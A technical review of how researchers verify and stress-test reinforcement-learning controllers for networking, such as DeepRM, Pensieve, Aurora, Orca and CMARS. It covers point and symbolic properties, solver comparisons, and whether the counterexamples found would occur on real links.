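Eliyahu and colleagues write that whiRL verified property 1 and found counterexamples for properties 2, 3 and 4. In their list, property 1 concerns a half-used cluster and five small jobs. But they then describe the result as a proof that DeepRM will start a single large job when all resources are free, which is property 2.

The description matches the 2019 results, in which only the requirement about the large job held. Eliyahu and colleagues may have written down the wrong number.

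The whiRL 2.0 results suggest the opposite. Amir and colleagues proved that when five identical jobs fill the queue, DeepRM gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting, whatever the level of resource use. The proof covers five small jobs on a half-used cluster, so the network they checked satisfies property 1. They also say the earlier paper verified a requirement about small jobs, but they describe the cluster as empty instead of half used, which matches neither of the original definitions.

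If both 2021 papers used the same network, property 1 holds and the number was right. The requirement about the large job would then have failed, unless that part of the text is also wrong. The whiRL 2.0 proof cannot settle this because it applies only to a full queue. The small-job result clearly changed between 2019 and the whiRL 2.0 study. A change of network could explain this, since Kazak and colleagues checked the released network and Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own variant.

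### Inputs meant only for display

DeepRM's grid images can represent the same situation with many different numbers. For example, infinitely many inputs represent half of the processors being busy. The designers included this range of values so that people could view the images, and it has no apparent importance for scheduling.

Kazak and colleagues found that these values could still change DeepRM's decision. Some settings triggered a bad choice even though all other inputs, including the waiting jobs, stayed the same. An engineer testing the scheduler would probably treat the two images as one case and try only one, so they could miss the failure.

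They do not report whether the simulator ever produces the values in their counterexamples. If it doesn't, the network could not have learned that the values are irrelevant, and the failures may never occur in use. If it does, DeepRM's choice of when to start a job depends partly on how the cluster is drawn.

For their network, Amir and colleagues instead let every input for resource use take any value from 0 to 1, which covers all levels of use and all display values together. They compared only the outputs for waiting and for the second job, and the second job always had the higher probability. Waiting is therefore never the network's most probable action when the queue is full of identical jobs, even if the cluster has no room.

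A single full-cluster counterexample might have been a rare combination of display values, but the proof shows that this DeepRM network makes the same mistake for every full cluster with five identical jobs. Amir and colleagues conclude that training biased the network towards the second job in the queue. However, they proved only that it gives the second job a higher probability than waiting, and one of the other four jobs could still have a higher probability than both.

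## How are failures found when nobody knows which scenario to ask about?

An engineer can easily say what Pensieve should do on a very fast or very slow link, but would struggle to say which of the six bitrates is right when the buffer holds 12 seconds of video and recent chunks arrived at 1,500 kilobits per second. The best choice depends on what the link does next, and designers train a neural network because they can't write that choice down as a rule. Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. therefore chose extreme scenarios, where the right action is obvious, so their checks would have missed a bad decision in the middle of the range.

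Zangooei and colleagues call such requirements point properties, because each is defined around fixed input values and a fixed expected action. An expert has to guess which inputs are worth checking, and each check covers only a small part of what the controller can encounter. Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning has no labelled examples that show the right output for many inputs. The name "point property" doesn't quite fit some of the whiRL checks, since the overloaded-link scenario allowed any sending ratio of 2 or more. But those checks still fixed the expected action in advance, which limited them to situations with an obvious answer.

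A requirement can avoid this limit by comparing two actions of the same controller. For example, even if nobody knows the right bitrate for a link of 1,500 kilobits per second, the controller should not choose a much lower bitrate when the link is slightly faster.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), Dethise, Canini and Narodytska measured how far Pensieve's inputs have to move before its decision changes. They took the roughly 110,000-parameter network that Pensieve's designers supplied and translated it into a mixed-integer program.

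The analysis started from one concrete set of input values and the bitrate Pensieve chooses for it. Each input i could then move up or down by at most ε·kᵢ, where kᵢ is the full range of that input. The solver searched within these limits for any set of values for which Pensieve chooses a different bitrate. Repeating the search with different values of ε gave the smallest ε at which the decision can change, to a precision of 0.001.

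They did this for two inputs: an invented case with constant throughput and an average buffer level, and a case from recorded data in which Pensieve gave high probability to several bitrates.

| Inputs allowed to change | Smallest ε, steady link | Smallest ε, uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| Throughput and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| Throughput only | 0.288 | 0.085 |
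| Buffer level only | 0.335 | 0.140 |

On the steady link, the decision changes when the buffer level alone shifts by about a third of its range. In the uncertain case, shifting every input by 4.2% of its range is enough to change it.

A small ε is not a fault by itself. Any controller that uses more than one bitrate has inputs on the border between two of them, where even a tiny change alters the decision. Moving from 1,850 to 1,200 kilobits per second at such a border is normal, while moving from 4,300 to 300 would be alarming. The values of ε don't distinguish between these two cases.

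Dethise and colleagues also tested what happens when some measurements are missing or wrong, by letting those inputs take any valid value while the rest stayed fixed. Wrong throughput histories could change Pensieve's decision in both cases, but wrong chunk sizes never could. Even if the next chunk appeared to be as large at 750 kilobits per second as at 4,300, Pensieve would choose the same bitrate. For download times on the steady link, the solver reached its one-hour limit without an answer, but it proved that the decision stays the same when only the four most recent download times can vary.

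Maps of Pensieve's decisions can help an engineer spot problems without stating a requirement first. Each map fixes all inputs except the buffer level and the throughput, and the solver finds the exact borders between the regions where Pensieve chooses different bitrates. With 6 seconds in the buffer and throughput below 1,250 kilobits per second, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate whether the previous chunk had the lowest or the second-lowest. Pensieve kept the previous bitrate in a band between the regions for these two bitrates, which prevents constant switching. However, a map shows only two of the 25 inputs, and fixing the others at different values would produce a different map.

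### A bitrate that is never the first choice

Earlier observers had noticed in recorded runs that Pensieve hardly ever chose certain bitrates, including 1,200 kilobits per second. Recorded runs can't show whether it would choose that bitrate under more favorable conditions. Dethise and colleagues therefore described the conditions that should favor 1,200 most: throughput constant at 1,200 kilobits per second, a previous chunk at the same bitrate, and a buffer neither very full nor very empty. The solver proved that 1,200 is never Pensieve's most probable choice under these conditions.

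They then dropped as many of the conditions as they could. The proof still held when only the four most recent throughput measurements were fixed at 1,200 and every other input could take any value. In their introduction, they claim more broadly that no input makes this bitrate the most probable, which the proof they describe does not show.

It is debatable whether this is a failure. A chunk at 1,200 kilobits per second takes exactly as long to download as to play on such a link, so a cautious player might prefer 750. Pensieve can still pick 1,200 when it samples from its probabilities. But the version that always takes the most probable action never uses 1,200, one of its six options, in the conditions that seem best suited to it. Checking a fixed scenario would have revealed this only if someone had already suspected it.

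The same method is less exact for RL-Cache, a learned policy that decides which objects a content delivery network should store. Its neurons use an exponential curve, which Dethise and colleagues replaced with a shifted ReLU. A proof about the replacement does not strictly apply to the original, although they found the difference negligible in practice. They checked only trivial requirements for RL-Cache, to see whether the method could handle a more complex network.

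### Attempts to reduce the guesswork

Testers can take inputs from recorded operation instead of choosing them by hand. Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues did this in *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* for controllers that VMware trained to manage resources in data centres. They sampled states from the training data and checked whether varying selected inputs of each state by 5% could change the controller's action. Their robustness score is the percentage of sampled states where the action provably stays the same. A second score measures how often the action moves in the expected direction as selected inputs rise.

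Four controllers trained about a week apart earned nearly equal rewards, between 131.5 and 132.1. Their robustness scores were also close, from 98.0 to 99.0, but their scores for moving in the expected direction ranged from 86.1 to 94.1. The controller with the best direction score stayed more robust than the others as the allowed variation grew. In a second experiment with five controllers trained on different workloads, the two with the highest rewards became unstable as the variation increased.

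These scores help an operator choose between controllers that earn similar rewards. They cover only states that occurred in training and the neighbourhoods around them, so they don't reflect failures elsewhere. The method also uses approximate bounds, so it can fail to prove that a controller is robust in a state where it is, which lowers the robustness score.

Huang, Lin and colleagues presented the tool UINT in 2023. Zangooei and colleagues describe it as another check of local robustness, encoded for a mixed-integer or SMT solver and centred on given input-output pairs. Someone therefore still has to supply those pairs.

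Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, count UINT among the tools that handle only a limited set of requirements and questions. Their own tool, Reinfier, removes a different guess, the threshold in a requirement. The user writes the threshold as a variable, and the tool searches for the breakpoint where the requirement changes from true to false. For example, the goal might be an output above 0 for every positive input, while the network's output is only certain to stay above −5. If the breakpoint moves to −2 after more training, the network has improved, though a yes-or-no check would have failed both times. The search resembles the binary search in whiRL 2.0, and the user still has to describe the scenario.

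### Comparing two copies of one network

Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, let the input vary instead of fixing it. One copy of the network receives an input x from anywhere in the allowed range, and an identical copy receives x + s, where s is a limited change. The solver searches over x and s together for a case where the two actions violate the required relationship.

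They tried this on CMARS, a controller they had built to divide radio capacity in a mobile network. The version they checked had 19 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 30 possible allocations. It met only one of three requirements, that a worse radio signal never reduces the allocation. It failed the robustness requirement because the solver found an input where a change of 0.0001 moved the allocation by 16 of the 30 units.

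The specialised solvers could not handle the integer variables in this encoding, so Zangooei and colleagues used the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi. A query took 0.87 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but the time grew to hours with wider layers.

In 2026, a larger group led by Zangooei published diffRL, which rewrites these comparisons in a form that specialised solvers accept. Zangooei and colleagues call the requirements it checks symbolic properties, because both the input and the expected action remain variables. Let π(x) be the controller's action for input x, X the range of inputs to cover, and f a function that compares two actions. Every symbolic property then has the form

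f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d, for every x in X and every allowed change s

The tolerance d is the largest acceptable difference. The checks use two versions of this formula.

- **Robustness:** |π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d, where every input can move up or down by at most ε. A small measurement error must not change the action by much.
- **Increasing monotonicity:** π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d, where one chosen input rises by at most ε and the others stay fixed. The action may rise freely but can drop by no more than d.

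(In the published formula for monotonicity, the two actions appear in the opposite order. Read literally, that would limit increases instead of drops, which contradicts the explanation beside it.)

For Pensieve, the chosen input can be the measured throughput, and the action is the bitrate's position in the list from lowest to highest. An engineer only needs to know that more throughput should not lead to a much lower bitrate. If the property fails, the solver returns the two inputs that violate it, a concrete scenario that nobody had to think of beforehand.

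Zangooei and colleagues mention other uses that they did not test. The second network could be a different controller, such as a trusted baseline, and the solver would search for conditions where the two disagree strongly. A property could also raise loss and delay together, or exclude histories with a trend that justifies the change in action.

### Splitting a property into forbidden pairs

Solvers work best when the output neuron with the highest score is specified in advance. A point property specifies it through the expected action. In a symbolic property, however, any of Pensieve's six bitrates could have the highest score in the first copy of the network, and any of the six could have it in the second.

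diffRL therefore lists the pairs of actions that would break the property and writes one query for each. For the pair (i, j), the solver looks for an x and an s such that

- action i has the highest score in the first copy, with input x
- action j has the highest score in the second copy, with input x + s

If the solver finds a solution for any forbidden pair, that solution is a counterexample. If it proves that no pair has one, the property holds for the whole range X. The split therefore adds no approximation.

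With M ordered actions, the number of pairs in which the action drops by at least d is

(M − d)(M − d + 1) / 2

For Pensieve, M is 6 and d is 3, which gives six pairs. The mildest of them are drops from 1,850 to 300 kilobits per second, from 2,850 to 750 and from 4,300 to 1,200. Robustness also forbids the six matching jumps upwards, for 12 queries in total. (Zangooei and colleagues write that a violation is a change of more than d levels, but the pairs they list include changes of exactly d.)

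The same count gives 28 queries for a controller with 15 allocations and d = 8, and 105 for one with 30 allocations and d = 16. Each query had a limit of 600 seconds, so running all 105 one after another could take up to 17.5 hours. Controllers with hundreds of possible actions would need far more queries, but the networking controllers that Zangooei and colleagues list have between 6 and 30 actions.

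### Pensieve at different stages of training

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, with layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and saved copies throughout training. They checked three properties with ε = 0.01:

1. A rise in measured throughput does not lower the bitrate by three or more levels.
2. A rise in the buffer level does not do so either.
3. Small changes to the inputs do not move the bitrate by three or more levels in either direction.

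Copies of the larger network from early in training broke the throughput property more often than later ones. The network therefore learned much of this rule during training, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include it. But a few violations remained in the last copies, and some queries that the solver had proved safe for one copy were unsafe for a later one. An operator who updates a controller's weights would have to repeat the checks, because a proof for the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones.

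The two networks earned almost the same reward throughout training, although the larger had 103,174 parameters and the smaller 27,142. For the throughput property, about 45% fewer queries went unanswered with the smaller network. A designer who wants a checkable controller could lose very little by choosing the smaller one. An answered query isn't necessarily a good result, since the answer may be a violation.

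Some counterexamples may describe impossible situations. In the throughput property, measured throughput rises while download times stay the same, which can't happen for chunks of a given size. A change of 0.01 may be small enough to pass as measurement error, but the starting input can already contain inconsistent throughputs and download times. Zangooei and colleagues accept that some histories are unlikely and suggest narrowing the ranges when a counterexample looks unrealistic. Including impossible situations doesn't affect their safe results.

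The tolerance also makes the property weaker than it sounds. A drop from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second passes because it is only two levels. If throughput rises in three small steps, the bitrate could fall from 4,300 to 1,850, then to 750, then to 300, without any single step breaking the rule. A pass therefore limits only sudden drops. With a tolerance of zero, the guarantees for small steps would add up to a guarantee for large increases in throughput as well.

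### What 70% coverage means

diffRL can check the full range of every input or only the middle part. At 60% coverage, for example, it removes the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of each input's range. The solvers answered most of the Pensieve queries at 60% and 80% coverage, but many more timed out at 100%, especially for robustness.

The percentage applies to each input separately. A state lies inside the checked region only if all of its inputs do, so the share of the total volume shrinks with every input. The version of Aurora that Zangooei and colleagues checked has nine inputs, and 70% coverage of each gives

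0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of the volume. In their version of Pensieve, six of the 25 inputs say which bitrates are available, and they assume that all are. With the other 19 free to vary, 80% coverage amounts to about 1.4% of the volume, and 60% to less than a hundredth of one percent.

The middle 4% could still contain most of the inputs a controller receives in practice, but trimming the ranges removes the extremes first. On an idle link, Aurora's latency ratio is close to 1, its lowest possible value. If Aurora's ranges were trimmed in the same way as Pensieve's, 70% coverage leaves out the idle link, where Eliyahu and colleagues found Aurora cutting its rate to the minimum.

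### A radio allocator that jumps from 3 units to 29

A mobile operator can divide its radio capacity among groups of users called slices, each with its own service agreement. CMARS sets how many units of capacity one slice receives. Its 19 inputs include recent breaches of the agreement, signal quality, free capacity and the demand from other slices, all scaled to between 0 and 1.

Zangooei and colleagues checked four CMARS networks, each with two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons and either 15 or 30 possible allocations. They checked three properties: higher demand elsewhere should not raise a slice's allocation, a worse signal should not lower it, and small input changes should not change it much.

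The most striking counterexample came from a network with two hidden layers and 30 allocations. The cell was almost idle, with few active devices, little traffic and no recent breaches, and CMARS gave the slice 3 units. It gave the slice 29 units after each input changed by at most 0.001, or 0.1% of its range, which is well within ordinary measurement error.

Such a jump is possible because CMARS has a separate output neuron for each allocation and chooses the allocation whose neuron scores highest. Nothing in this design makes the score for 29 units resemble the score for 28, or keeps it far below the score for 3. If 3 and 29 tie for the highest score, an arbitrarily small change in the measurements can switch the decision from one to the other. More precise measurements would therefore make this failure rarer but wouldn't eliminate it.

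A network with 15 allocations failed in a busier state, with queues about half full, many active devices and some recent breaches. A small change moved its allocation from 9 units to 1. The score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch was more than a near-tie between two options. This failure is more worrying than 26 surplus units in an idle cell, which may harm nobody for a while. A slice that suddenly loses eight of its nine units under moderate load will probably break its service agreement.

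The two networks with 30 allocations broke the fewest properties, but their threshold d was 16, so an unexplained shift of 15 units would still have passed. Adding a third layer made the results much worse for the networks with 15 allocations, while both networks with 30 did well. Four networks are too few to show how depth affects safety, but they do show that a deeper network is not always safer.

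### Aurora over its full input range

Aurora outputs a continuous number instead of choosing from a list, so diffRL needs no forbidden pairs. Zangooei and colleagues used a retrained version with three layers of 128 ReLU neurons and a history of three intervals. This version is much larger than the original, and its results don't support definite conclusions about the networks that Eliyahu and colleagues or Amir and colleagues checked.

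In this version, Aurora draws its action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean set by the network. A property is violated if changing the inputs by at most 0.01 moves the mean from 0.25 or higher to −0.25 or lower. The three properties cover a rise in the share of packets acknowledged, a fall in the latency ratio, and small changes to any of the inputs. The first two changes are signs of a less congested link, so neither is a reason to switch from speeding up to slowing down.

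At 70% coverage, all three solvers proved all three properties. At 100%, Gurobi found a violation of each, and the other two solvers ran out of time. The failures therefore occur when at least one input is outside the middle of its range, and random tests of ordinary conditions might rarely include such inputs.

The three violations are not independent. A small rise in acknowledged packets is one of the small changes that the robustness property covers, so any violation of the first property also violates the robustness property. The same applies to latency.

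The result for acknowledged packets also depends on how that input is defined. Zangooei and colleagues describe it as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent, the inverse of the sending ratio in the original Aurora. If the retrained network kept the original ratio, a rise would mean more loss, and slowing down would be the correct response. The latency property doesn't have this ambiguity.

Because Aurora draws its action at random, a change in the mean does not always change the direction. At the limits of the violation, the chance that the first action is positive and the second negative is

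Φ(μ/σ)² = Φ(0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 0.48

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Zangooei and colleagues state a probability of about 40%, but their formula gives about 48%. For comparison, two independent draws with the mean unchanged at 0.25 would go from positive to negative about 21% of the time.

With the original α, a mean of 0.25 or −0.25 changes the rate by only about 0.6%, and checking single decisions can't show whether Aurora would keep slowing down.

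### Which solver worked best?

Zangooei and colleagues ran the same queries on Marabou, Gurobi and alpha-beta-CROWN, and no solver was best on every controller.

| Controller | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Could not handle the network's split inputs | Answered some queries the other solver could not | Answered some queries the other solver could not |
| CMARS, two layers | Some timeouts | Answered every query | Some timeouts |
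| CMARS, three layers, 15 allocations | Up to 30% more violations than Gurobi | Some timeouts | Fewer violations than Marabou in most CMARS tests |
| CMARS, three layers, 30 allocations | Fewer proofs than Gurobi, same number of violations | Some timeouts | Answered every query |
| Aurora, 70% coverage | Proved all three properties | Proved all three | Proved all three |
| Aurora, 100% coverage | Timed out on all three | Violations of all three | Timed out on all three |

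For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the answered queries were answered by only one of the two usable solvers. For the smaller network, the share was about 35%. Running several solvers is therefore worthwhile, especially on larger networks.

Gurobi performed strongly here, whereas the best tools in the solver competition used linear bounds and graphics processors. The controllers are much smaller than many networks in the competition, which suits an optimiser that treats every neuron exactly. Zangooei and colleagues also report running all experiments on a machine with an Intel server processor and mention no graphics card, so alpha-beta-CROWN may have lacked its main advantage. They did adapt it to these queries by using the conditions on the output scores to tighten its bounds and by splitting input ranges instead of neurons.

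The comparison reports that alpha-beta-CROWN answered every query for the CMARS network with three layers and 30 allocations, but also that it detected fewer violations than Marabou. If both statements apply to this network, at least one solver gave a wrong answer, because a solver that answers every query correctly finds every violation. The second statement may refer only to the other CMARS networks.

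### What symbolic properties cannot catch

A controller that always takes the same action passes every robustness and monotonicity check. Zangooei and colleagues point this out and recommend the checks only for controllers that already earn a good reward. A Pensieve that requested the lowest bitrate for every chunk would satisfy all three of its properties. An Aurora that slowed down in every state would also pass, because it would never switch from speeding up to slowing down.

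Symbolic properties find inconsistent decisions, so they can also miss consistently wrong ones in controllers that behave well elsewhere. Suppose Aurora slows down on every idle link and on all similar links. Small changes to the inputs in that region then never make it speed up, so a symbolic check finds nothing wrong. A point property that requires Aurora to speed up on an idle link would expose the fault, but writing such a property still requires somebody to specify the right action.

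The actions of some controllers have no natural order. DeepRM, for example, chooses which job to start, and job 4 is not "more" than job 2, so a rule about whether actions rise or fall is meaningless for it. Zangooei and colleagues leave such controllers to future work, along with those that choose at random from a list of actions.

Experts no longer choose individual inputs, but they still choose the property, its direction, the range of each input, the size of the change and the tolerance. Zangooei and colleagues suggest finding candidate properties automatically, by searching recorded traffic for inputs that nearly always push the action in the same direction. This could reveal rules that an expert would overlook, but it could also turn a controller's faulty behavior into a rule, because the patterns reflect what the controller already does. An engineer would still have to decide whether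 it should behave that way.

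## Do these failures occur in a running network?

At least one learned controller, Orca, has failed this way on running software. On an emulated link with spare capacity, it kept its congestion window small for a long stretch, much as Aurora cuts its sending rate on an idle link in the whiRL counterexample. The evidence for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM is weaker. Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. do not report replaying their counterexamples in a simulator or on a link, and both advise caution about the negative results.

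Kazak and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some of the systems contain "sanity checks" that override the neural network when it might choose badly, and the results depend on the training data and the length of training. Eliyahu and colleagues repeat both reasons and add that they checked variants of the three systems. There is also doubt about the inputs, because some of the histories may never arise and the limits that define each scenario are partly arbitrary.

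### Were the checked networks the real ones?

The 2019 violations are in the Pensieve and DeepRM networks that the designers had released. The doubt about variants applies to Custard and all the whiRL results.

The retrained ReLU versions of Aurora earned rewards similar to the original's, but the 16 networks trained by Amir and colleagues showed that similar rewards are weak evidence of similar behavior. The original Aurora may not have the idle-link fault, and it may break a requirement that the ReLU version meets. The counterexample does show that Aurora's training method can produce a network with this fault, which matters to anyone who plans to use that method again.

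More training would probably not have removed the fault. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated their checks after each of Aurora's seven training episodes. The network met two of its four requirements after the first episode and broke the other two in every check. They tested only one training run with one reward function, so different data might still help.

The checks also assume that the controller always takes its highest-scoring action. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that random choice can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck. This could matter a lot for Pensieve, which requests the lowest bitrate eight times in a row in the longest counterexample. If it sampled its action and gave the lowest bitrate a probability p each time, the chance of eight in a row would be p⁸, which is about 66% for p = 0.95 but less than 2% for p = 0.6. The published result does not include the values of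 p.

Randomness would help Aurora less on an idle link. Suppose the network's output averages −0.2 and the controller adds noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each step changes the logarithm of the rate by about 0.025 times the output, so the noise averages out and the rate still falls by about 0.5% per step, halving in about 140 steps. An occasional random increase doesn't correct the fault either, because Aurora's inputs on an idle link are the same at every rate.

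### Would a safeguard catch the mistake?

Kazak and colleagues don't say which of the systems contain sanity checks or what those checks do, so it is hard to judge how many of the violations the checks would stop. A rule that forbids high bitrates when the buffer is nearly empty would prevent Pensieve's slow-link errors, but not low bitrates on a fast link.

Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the description of how one state leads to the next, so that whiRL would check the whole system instead of the neural network alone. They leave this to future work. Until someone does it, a counterexample shows what the network would choose, and an engineer has to check separately whether the choice takes effect.

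### What does it cost when DeepRM picks an impossible job?

DeepRM's violations on a full cluster are a good test of whether these failures occur in a running network, because Mao and colleagues describe exactly how their simulator handles the scheduler's choices. The simulator pauses its clock while DeepRM chooses. If DeepRM picks a job that fits, the simulator reserves the first period in which all the resources the job needs are free, and DeepRM can then pick another. If DeepRM makes an impossible choice, the simulator treats it as waiting and moves the clock forward by one step.

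In the violation with five large jobs, each job needs the entire cluster for the full length of the schedule in DeepRM's input. None can fit while anything else is running, so picking one leads to the same next state and reward as waiting. The violation therefore does no harm in the simulator.

With five small jobs, the result depends on how far ahead the cluster is full. If all of the next 20 steps are full, picking a small job again has the same effect as waiting. If the cluster is full now but has room in three steps, the simulator schedules the job for then. This choice is valid and probably good, since the job could not have started sooner. Neither Kazak and colleagues nor Eliyahu and colleagues say which case they mean by a fully used cluster, but the violation is harmless in both.

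An impossible choice could delay work unnecessarily when the queue holds jobs of different sizes. If DeepRM picks a large job that doesn't fit while a small one does, the clock advances and the small job waits needlessly. The published violations don't cover this case, because all five jobs in each scenario are identical. A real cluster manager would also need a simple check to make impossible choices as harmless as they are in the simulator.

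The violation on the half-used cluster is different, because the five small jobs that DeepRM holds back would all fit. Holding them back is a serious mistake by the designers' own measure. Each unfinished job of length 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, so one needless step of waiting lowers the reward by 5. If the jobs have just arrived, the wait also doubles their slowdown from 1 to 2.

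However, all four requirements test DeepRM on jobs unlike any it was trained on. Mao and colleagues trained it on jobs that each needed 25% to 50% of the cluster's capacity for one resource and 5% to 10% for the other. The small jobs in the checks need 10% of each resource. The large jobs need 100% of each for 20 steps, while the longest training job lasted 15. Testing on unfamiliar jobs is reasonable for a scheduler meant for general use, but the violations are weak evidence of how DeepRM behaves on the workloads where it scored well.

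### Can the inputs arise on a real link?

A solver may return a history that no real system produces. Kazak and colleagues reduced this risk for Pensieve by keeping the throughputs realistic for each download history.

Aurora's idle-link scenario is easy to reach, since a lone sender that uses less than the link's capacity usually has no loss and almost constant delay. The overloaded-link scenario is harder to reach, because the link has to lose at least half of the packets for ten intervals while latency stays within 1% of its minimum.

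A full queue of q packets on a link that carries c packets per second adds q/c seconds of delay. The smallest queue in Aurora's training held two packets, which adds 4 milliseconds on the fastest training link and 20 milliseconds on the slowest. Even on the fastest link, this delay stays within 1% of the base latency only if the base latency is at least 400 milliseconds, which is near the top of the training range. Aurora therefore had little chance to learn about this scenario. On a link that carries 5,000 packets per second, or about 60 megabits per second, the same queue adds only 0.4 milliseconds, so any base latency above 40 milliseconds is enough. The scenario is therefore quite possible on an ordinary fast link with a very small buffer.

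The same measurements could also come from a faulty link that drops half of its packets at random. Slowing down would not reduce the loss rate on such a link, so the right action is less obvious than the requirement implies.

Amir and colleagues' simulations of a link with a shallow buffer support the concern about overload. More than half of the 16 Aurora networks did not perform well when their inputs came from a simulator rather than a solver, although the simulations did not replay the whiRL counterexample.

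The limits in these scenarios, which Eliyahu and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc", weaken their proofs more than their counterexamples. Widening the range of allowed ratios can easily add a violation that the proof didn't cover, but it can't remove one already found, because a history with every ratio below 1.01 also lies in the range up to 1.05.

### Orca on an emulated link

Yang and colleagues ran Orca as working software, with TCP Cubic in a modified Linux kernel, and sent real packets over an emulated link. They built bandwidth traces by hand with frequent but controlled changes in capacity and looked for cases where Orca behaved badly.

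On one of these traces, Orca normally used most of the available bandwidth. Yang and colleagues then changed the delay measurement by a random amount between −5% and +5% before passing it to the neural network. They argue that errors of this size are realistic because receivers delay some acknowledgements and traffic in the opposite direction can delay others. With the noise, Orca kept its window small even when the measured delay was close to the minimum and left much of the link unused, although it chose a larger window for similar inputs without the noise.

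Orca also failed on another trace with no added noise. About 17 seconds into the run, delay was low and Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 packets to fill the free capacity. Orca repeatedly reduced it to below 50. Orca multiplies Cubic's window by 2^(2a), where a is its output, so a must have been below −0.5, more than halfway to the strongest cut it can make. The sending rate dropped suddenly and stayed low for a long time.

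Orca kept slowing down on a link with spare capacity, as in Aurora's idle-link failure. Its underlying handwritten rule computed a sensible window, but the design lets the neural network override that rule. Yang and colleagues note that Orca may not recover once it enters such a state.

Both examples come from traces that Yang and colleagues designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often Orca fails on ordinary links. A broader test used 18 synthetic traces and four based on real-world measurements, three of them from commercial mobile networks. With up to 5% delay noise, Orca's use of the link fell by as much as 18%, while the version that Yang and colleagues had trained with formal checks lost at most 2%. On some traces the noise improved Orca's performance, apparently because it moved Orca away from a poor decision.

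### How well do failed checks predict lost throughput?

Yang and colleagues also ran a formal check at every decision during these tests, so its results can be compared directly with the outcomes. The robustness requirement was that a change of up to 5% in measured delay should not change the window by more than 1%. The check divided the range of possible delays into 50 parts and tried to prove the requirement for each. It succeeded on all 50 parts in fewer than 5% of Orca's decisions.

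Over 95% of decisions failed the requirement, but the throughput loss was at most 18%, partly because the requirement is very strict. A 1% change in the window corresponds to a change of only about 0.007 in Orca's output, which ranges from −1 to 1. Many failed decisions may have changed the window by 2% or 3%, with little effect on the connection.

The proof method also overstates the failures because it relies on interval bounds. A controller can fail the check without breaking the requirement, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The next decision can also correct a bad one, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The number of failed checks is therefore a poor guide to the loss in performance, although Orca's throughput was sensitive to noise.

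The performance requirement, that Orca should not shrink its window after a period of short queues, is more closely related to the failure on the second trace. Orca passed the check for an average of 14% to 43% of the parts, depending on the traces and buffer size. For the rest, the check could not rule out the kind of cut that kept Orca's window below 50.

### Do handwritten controllers fail too?

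The adversarial tests in *CCLab* show that these failures do occur in a running network. Learned controllers lost less bandwidth in the tests than handwritten ones. Chen and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and ran all the controllers over an emulated link with a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds. At each interval, the adversary observed the state of the network and then either falsified a measurement or changed the link's bandwidth.

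Chen and colleagues first designed the adversary to lower the reward used to train Orca. It mostly made queues longer for Orca and Canopy, but it made BBR and TCP Vegas send less, which also shortened their queues. The researchers could not tell which controllers it had harmed more. They therefore changed the adversary's goal to reducing bandwidth use and penalized it whenever the queuing delay fell below the controller's normal average. Under these rules, a controller that lost bandwidth did not get shorter queues in return.

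When the adversary could change the estimate of the minimum round-trip time by up to 5%, Orca's bandwidth use fell from 81.4% to 80.5%, while BBR's fell by 4.5 percentage points. With changes of up to 50%, Orca lost about 8 points, Canopy 3, Vegas 11 and BBR 15. An error of 50% is not realistic, so Chen and colleagues present these tests as a way to diagnose how much each controller depends on this estimate.

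The small loss at 5% is not directly comparable with the 18% that Yang and colleagues measured. They disturbed the queuing delay, while Chen and colleagues disturbed the minimum round-trip time. The 18% is also the worst result on any trace, while the loss of less than one point is an average over 14 traces. An average can hide much worse results. In the same *CCLab* test, Orca's mean queuing delay rose only from 4.3 to 4.5 milliseconds, but its 95th-percentile delay rose from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds.

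In the bandwidth tests, the adversary could set the capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Chen and colleagues kept the worst trace found for each of the six controllers and ran every controller on all six traces. The table shows the share of available bandwidth that each controller used.

| Controller | Type | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
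| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Cubic | Handwritten | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| TCP Illinois | Handwritten | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| TCP Vegas | Handwritten | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| TCP LP | Handwritten | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that the learned controllers are more robust. The evidence in the column before it is less clear. Cubic lost 7.7 percentage points on the trace built against it, and Orca lost 10.1 on the trace built against Orca. On that second trace, Cubic used 95.4% of the bandwidth, about ten points more than Orca. Orca was better than Cubic on four of the six traces, and clearly better on some of them, but it has weaknesses that Cubic does not share.

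Bandwidth in the traces also changes far less smoothly than on most real links. To keep the traces plausible, Chen and colleagues limited the average change from one step to the next to 48 megabits per second. But values drawn at random from the full range would change by only about 32 megabits per second on average, so the limit rules out little besides constant jumps between the two extremes.

TCP LP did poorly because it backs off as soon as it detects a queue. The adversary made bandwidth rise and fall repeatedly, so that a little more delay built up in each cycle. When the smoothed delay crossed LP's threshold, LP cut its window sharply. It then grew the window so slowly that the next cycle triggered another cut before the window could recover. Orca used about 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace. Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers change their windows much more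 abruptly than the handwritten ones, which lets them follow sudden changes in capacity.

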